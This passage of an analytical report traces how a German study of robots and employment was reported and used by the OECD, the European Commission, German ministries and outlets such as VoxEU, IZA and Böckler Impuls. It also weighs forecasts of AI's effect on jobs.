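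The results may not hold for future automation. In *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt* ("The work that won't come back"), an essay for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, Fersen (2026) points out that automation takes over some tasks and creates others, and that the offset has always depended on people doing the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines. Earlier technologies replaced muscle power and then office routines, which left plenty for people to do. If AI takes on mental work in general and robots become dexterous, machines could do the new tasks too, and the offset would end.

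The reasoning is sound if the condition fails, and the German study can't show whether it will. The jobs that offset the losses in that study were in IT, cleaning, security and other business services, which the robots of the time could not perform. AI already does some of the IT work. But cost matters as well as ability. Fersen concedes that human work will remain worthwhile as long as machines are scarce and expensive, and that factories and robots take far longer to build than software takes to spread.

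Cost is also central to a model by Daron Acemoglu and Jonas Loebbing. In LMU Munich's interview *Automation and Polarization* (2026), Loebbing explains that firms have mostly automated jobs in the middle of the pay scale, because low-paid workers were too cheap to be worth replacing and highly paid work was too complex. In their simulation for the United States, more capable AI makes it profitable to replace low-paid workers too, so jobs in cleaning and security would no longer be safe from automation. Loebbing calls this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

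So far, studies of AI mostly find that total employment has stayed stable. According to the Kiel Institute's *AI is transforming job profiles* (2026), firms that use AI intensively hire skilled workers more often while simple office tasks decline, and overall employment does not change much. Fersen cites Danish research that found no measurable effect on earnings or hours two years after the release of ChatGPT, and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. He thinks such results describe an early phase, in which AI mainly helps the people who use it.

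In German forecasts, job gains and losses also roughly balance. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026), Andrea Nahles, the head of the Federal Employment Agency, predicts that AI will eliminate 800,000 jobs within 15 years and create a similar number. In a scenario by the IAB, the agency's research institute, some 1.6 million jobs are created or lost over 15 years, but the total ends up about the same as it would be without the advance of AI. According to Fersen, the new jobs in that scenario come mainly from new business models that need workers. The scenario therefore assumes that people will do the new tasks. That is the point in dispute, so the scenario can't serve as evidence against him.

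The closest parallel to the German robot findings concerns young people. Fersen cites a Stanford University analysis of American payroll data, in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower in June 2026 than if it had followed the trend in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The Stanford researchers call this a pattern, not yet proof that AI is the cause. German manufacturers adjusted to robots in much the same way, by hiring fewer newcomers, but service firms hired the young people the factories no longer took.

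## How have the OECD, the European Commission and German ministries used the findings?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, also used the German study's finding about the burden on newcomers. It cited the 2017 paper only for that point, in a chapter of its yearly *Employment Outlook* (OECD, 2019).

A citation shows only that someone knew of a study. An argument relies on the study if removing the study would weaken it. Tracing a law or programme to the study requires stronger evidence, such as a bill whose explanatory notes name it or a minister who gives it as a reason. A policy's agreement with the findings is weak evidence of influence, because governments were promoting retraining long before economists had data on robots.

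### The OECD

In his OECD chapter, Paolo Falco explained job polarisation, the decline of middle-skilled jobs relative to high-skilled and low-skilled ones. He pointed out that polarisation can occur without anyone losing a job, because the share of middle-skilled jobs also falls if older workers retire from them and fewer young people take them up. He cited the CEPR edition of the 2017 paper and a forthcoming OECD study for this point.

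He used the paper correctly, and the later revisions left the point largely unchanged, but the German evidence is narrower than his claim. The OECD counts office clerks as middle-skilled, along with craft workers and machine operators, and attributes most of the polarisation to changes within industries rather than to the decline of manufacturing. The German study mainly shows that fewer young people went into manufacturing.

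Falco does not use the German study's best-known result, that total employment did not fall, to argue that a jobless future is unlikely. He relies on the long rise in employment rates, research into how technology creates demand for labour, and an OECD estimate that 14 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation. "High risk" means a probability of at least 70 percent, calculated from the tasks that workers do. As Falco notes, the estimate covers potential job losses but not the jobs that technology may create. The German study measured both losses and gains for a technology already in use, although with wide margins of error. Falco's example of local job creation comes from the United States, where Enrico Moretti found that each new high-tech job led to five others in the same community.

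The German result also doesn't seem to have influenced the chapter's recommendations. Falco calls for income support, help that starts before a dismissal, and retraining, and is particularly concerned about factory workers who lose their jobs in their forties or fifties. According to the paper he cites, such workers in Germany mostly kept their jobs, and the people affected were those who never got a factory job. Falco does report that, on average across the OECD, young people without a degree had become more likely to be out of both work and education, but he doesn't relate this to the German finding.

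In his OECD chapter, Falco writes that technology, and to a lesser extent globalisation, can explain most of the fall in labour's share of income. The 2017 paper made a similar claim about robots, which Dauth and his co-authors later dropped. Falco's chapter does not depend on that claim because he cites the OECD's own research.

By 2023 the OECD had turned its attention to AI. In *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, a chapter of that year's *Employment Outlook*, Green (2023) found little evidence so far that AI had reduced employment. He cites no version of the German study. He cites Falco's chapter for the consensus that earlier waves of automation left demand for labour strong, but Falco had made that case without the German result, so this citation is not an indirect use of it.

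Some of Green's points are still close to the German findings. He suggests that firms may avoid layoffs by letting their workforce shrink through retirements and voluntary departures. He also recommends that unions and employers arrange for workers whose jobs are at risk to stay on in different roles, much as Dauth and colleagues observed in German plants. Green drew on surveys, case studies and research on AI, so the similarity seems to reflect separate evidence for the same conclusions rather than the influence of the German research.

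### The European Commission

Much the same caution applies to the European Commission, whose staff also recommend education and training as the answer to automation. The Commission's *Employment and Social developments in Europe 2018* (2018) supports this recommendation with simulations from a labour market model. The simulation for Germany assumes a new technology that makes low-qualified workers easier to replace. In the long run, firms in the model invest more and employ more people with medium and high qualifications, while low-qualified workers lose jobs and pay.

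The German study had different results. In the 2017 paper, the workers who lost earnings were mainly those with a completed apprenticeship, who count as medium-qualified and gain jobs in the Commission's simulation. The 2021 paper showed no clear difference between skill groups. The two approaches don't strictly conflict, since the simulation assumes which workers the technology replaces, while industrial robots took over the work of trained machine operators. But a government planning its training programmes around the simulation would worry most about people without qualifications, while one relying on the 2017 paper would worry about its skilled factory workers.

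### How the message reached the public

In September 2017, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2017) summarised the main findings of their 2017 paper for a wider audience in *The rise of robots in the German labour market*, a column on CEPR's website VoxEU. These findings included lower earnings for many exposed workers and a fall in labour's share of income. They concluded that robots had not been major job killers "so far" but had brought notable shifts in who gained and who lost. They made no policy proposal and didn't discuss whether the state should compensate the losers.

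The column's abstract is more positive than the full text. It covers total employment, job security and young entrants, but omits the lower earnings and the falling labour share. Anyone who read only the abstract would have learned that unions and works councils helped workers keep their jobs, but not that, in the authors' view at the time, this was in exchange for lower wages. RIETI, a research institute attached to Japan's economy ministry, reprinted the full column, including the findings on wages and the labour share.

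Another early report came from the IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn. Despite its headline, IZA World of Labor's *Influx of robots has “no aggregate effect” on German employment levels* kept most of the qualifications. It reported that robots kept newcomers from entering manufacturing and that wage inequality was rising.

The IZA, however, overstated the evidence on pay. It reported that the wages of low- and medium-skilled workers had "declined significantly", but the study compared workers more exposed to robots with those less exposed. If a machine operator's pay rose by 10 percent while a similar but less exposed worker's pay rose by 12 percent, the study would record a loss even though neither wage had fallen.

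The same report ends by recommending that policy help people and firms use information technology more flexibly and creatively. This recommendation comes from Michael Gibbs, who had written for the IZA on technology and job design. The German authors had proposed nothing similar, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for their study's conclusion.

Böckler Impuls, the Hans Böckler Foundation's bulletin, gave the fullest account in October 2017. Its headline described robots as no job killers so far, but the article reported that most employees had not benefited from higher productivity. It attributed the loss of 275,000 factory jobs to reduced hiring of young people, not dismissals. It also reported that a large part of the workforce earned less because of automation, which is too broad a claim because the earnings results covered only manufacturing workers.

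The bulletin also came closest to a political demand. It reported the authors' view that finding a way to offset the fall in labour's share was an important task for the future, but it did not name a tax, a wage policy or any other measure. The study gave the foundation evidence for a concern it already had. Next to the article, the foundation advertised a book by its own commission on the future of work, with the question of how employees could get a fair share of the gains from digital technology.

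The table lists which of the 2017 findings each text passed on from the study.

| | Total employment unchanged | Fewer young people entering manufacturing | Lower pay for many exposed workers | Lower labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' column, full text | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Authors' column, abstract | yes | yes | no | no |
| IZA World of Labor | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Böckler Impuls, 2017 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
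| OECD, 2019 chapter | no | yes | no | no |

The early users therefore reported the findings fairly well, and the one about young people appears in every row. But the texts that followed the 2017 paper most faithfully also repeated the most claims that were later abandoned. All of these texts predate the 2021 paper, so their writers could not have known. The column and the bulletin are still in circulation, however, and people who read them today will find the claim that robots lowered the labour share without learning that the final paper has no estimate of it.

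Central banks also helped circulate the early results. The Opportunity and Inclusive Growth Institute, part of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, issued the 2018 version by Dauth and colleagues as a working paper. In December 2018 they presented it in Frankfurt at a joint workshop of the European Central Bank and CEPR, where their slides listed falling wages and a falling labour share among the main results. Economists at the central banks thus heard the stronger version of the findings, although hosting a talk or issuing a working paper does not commit a central bank to the conclusions.

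The slides also explained differently why workers kept their jobs. The 2017 column had emphasised unions that accepted lower pay to save jobs, whereas the Frankfurt slides emphasised the law on dismissals. A German employer who wants to dismiss someone has to argue that the person can't take another job in the firm. That is difficult when business is good, so it may be easier to retrain them. The two explanations are compatible, but the first would support flexible wage agreements and the second would support keeping strict rules on dismissal. Neither the column nor the slides contained a test that could distinguish between them.

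### The works council study in policy outlets

Policy outlets have also covered the later study of works councils, which Südekum did not co-write. In a summary for *EconPol Forum*, a policy journal, Findeisen and colleagues concluded that labour market institutions can benefit both incumbent workers and firms. They added that works councils hold down inequality partly by limiting the earnings gains of employees outside production when firms introduce robots.

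The Hans Böckler Foundation's account was more enthusiastic. *Mitbestimmter Fortschritt nützt allen* ("Co-determined progress benefits everyone"), published in its bulletin Böckler Impuls in 2025, reports the gains in job security and training, and notes that the effect on job security disappears where labour is scarce. But it does not mention that plants with works councils hired fewer people around the time the robots arrived, or that other employees' earnings rose less. Its claim about "everyone" therefore overlooks people looking for a job, although the same bulletin had reported in 2017 that young people bore the burden of automation.

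The article also credits works councils with faster productivity growth after automation. The link appears in the data, but the article mentions another possible explanation. Plants with works councils more often buy large, highly productive robots, which could account for some or all of the difference. The finding that councils do not seem to block automation is better supported, since plants with and without them used and adopted robots at similar rates. That finding may be more useful to a government deciding whether to strengthen works councils, because it answers a common objection to them.

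### German ministries and Südekum's own posts

The German government's robotics strategies address different concerns from the study. A German-language review of robot research and policy by Jurkat, Klump and Schneider describes the strategies' aims as competitiveness and technological sovereignty, roughly the ability to develop and obtain key technologies without depending on other countries. A finding that robots do not reduce total employment makes such strategies easier to defend, but it isn't a reason for adopting them. The review cites the 2021 paper, so at least some of the German discussion of robotics policy now uses that paper rather than the drafts. Jurkat and Schneider note that the opinions they give are their own, not those of the IFR or the German engineering association VDMA.

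The Federal Employment Agency has a closer connection with the study, because its research institute, the IAB, published the 2017 paper and supplied the employment records. That involvement doesn't show whether the agency changed its advice to school-leavers or its spending on training in response to the findings.

The labour ministry's connection to the findings is looser. According to iMOVE's *Rapid action needed for people to meet challenges of changing world*, Hubertus Heil, then labour minister, joined the head of the OECD in Berlin to launch the 2019 *Employment Outlook*. The report has more than 300 pages, and the sentence that draws on the study of German robots is on page 65. Heil's presence at the launch is not evidence that he knew of the study or acted on it.

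Südekum has been close to government for years. Finance minister Lars Klingbeil appointed him personal representative for macroeconomic development in 2025. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, his employer, describes the post as honorary and independent in *Jens Südekum becomes personal advisor to Finance Minister Klingbeil*, and states that he does not become part of the ministry. The university also mentions that he has advised the European Commission, the OECD and the World Trade Organization, but does not say on what subjects.

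He also belongs to the economics ministry's scientific advisory board. According to the Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf notice, he has been a member since 2020, but his membership is suspended while he advises the finance minister. Das Progressive Zentrum, a Berlin think tank, lists the same membership using the ministry's name from the previous government.

These posts show that ministers value his judgement as an economist, but not that the robot research shaped policy. He advises Klingbeil on macroeconomic and fiscal questions, and the university names globalisation, structural change and fiscal policy as the expertise he brings. Automation is a kind of structural change, so he may well draw on the study in his advice. Crediting the study with a particular decision would still require a document or statement that connects them.
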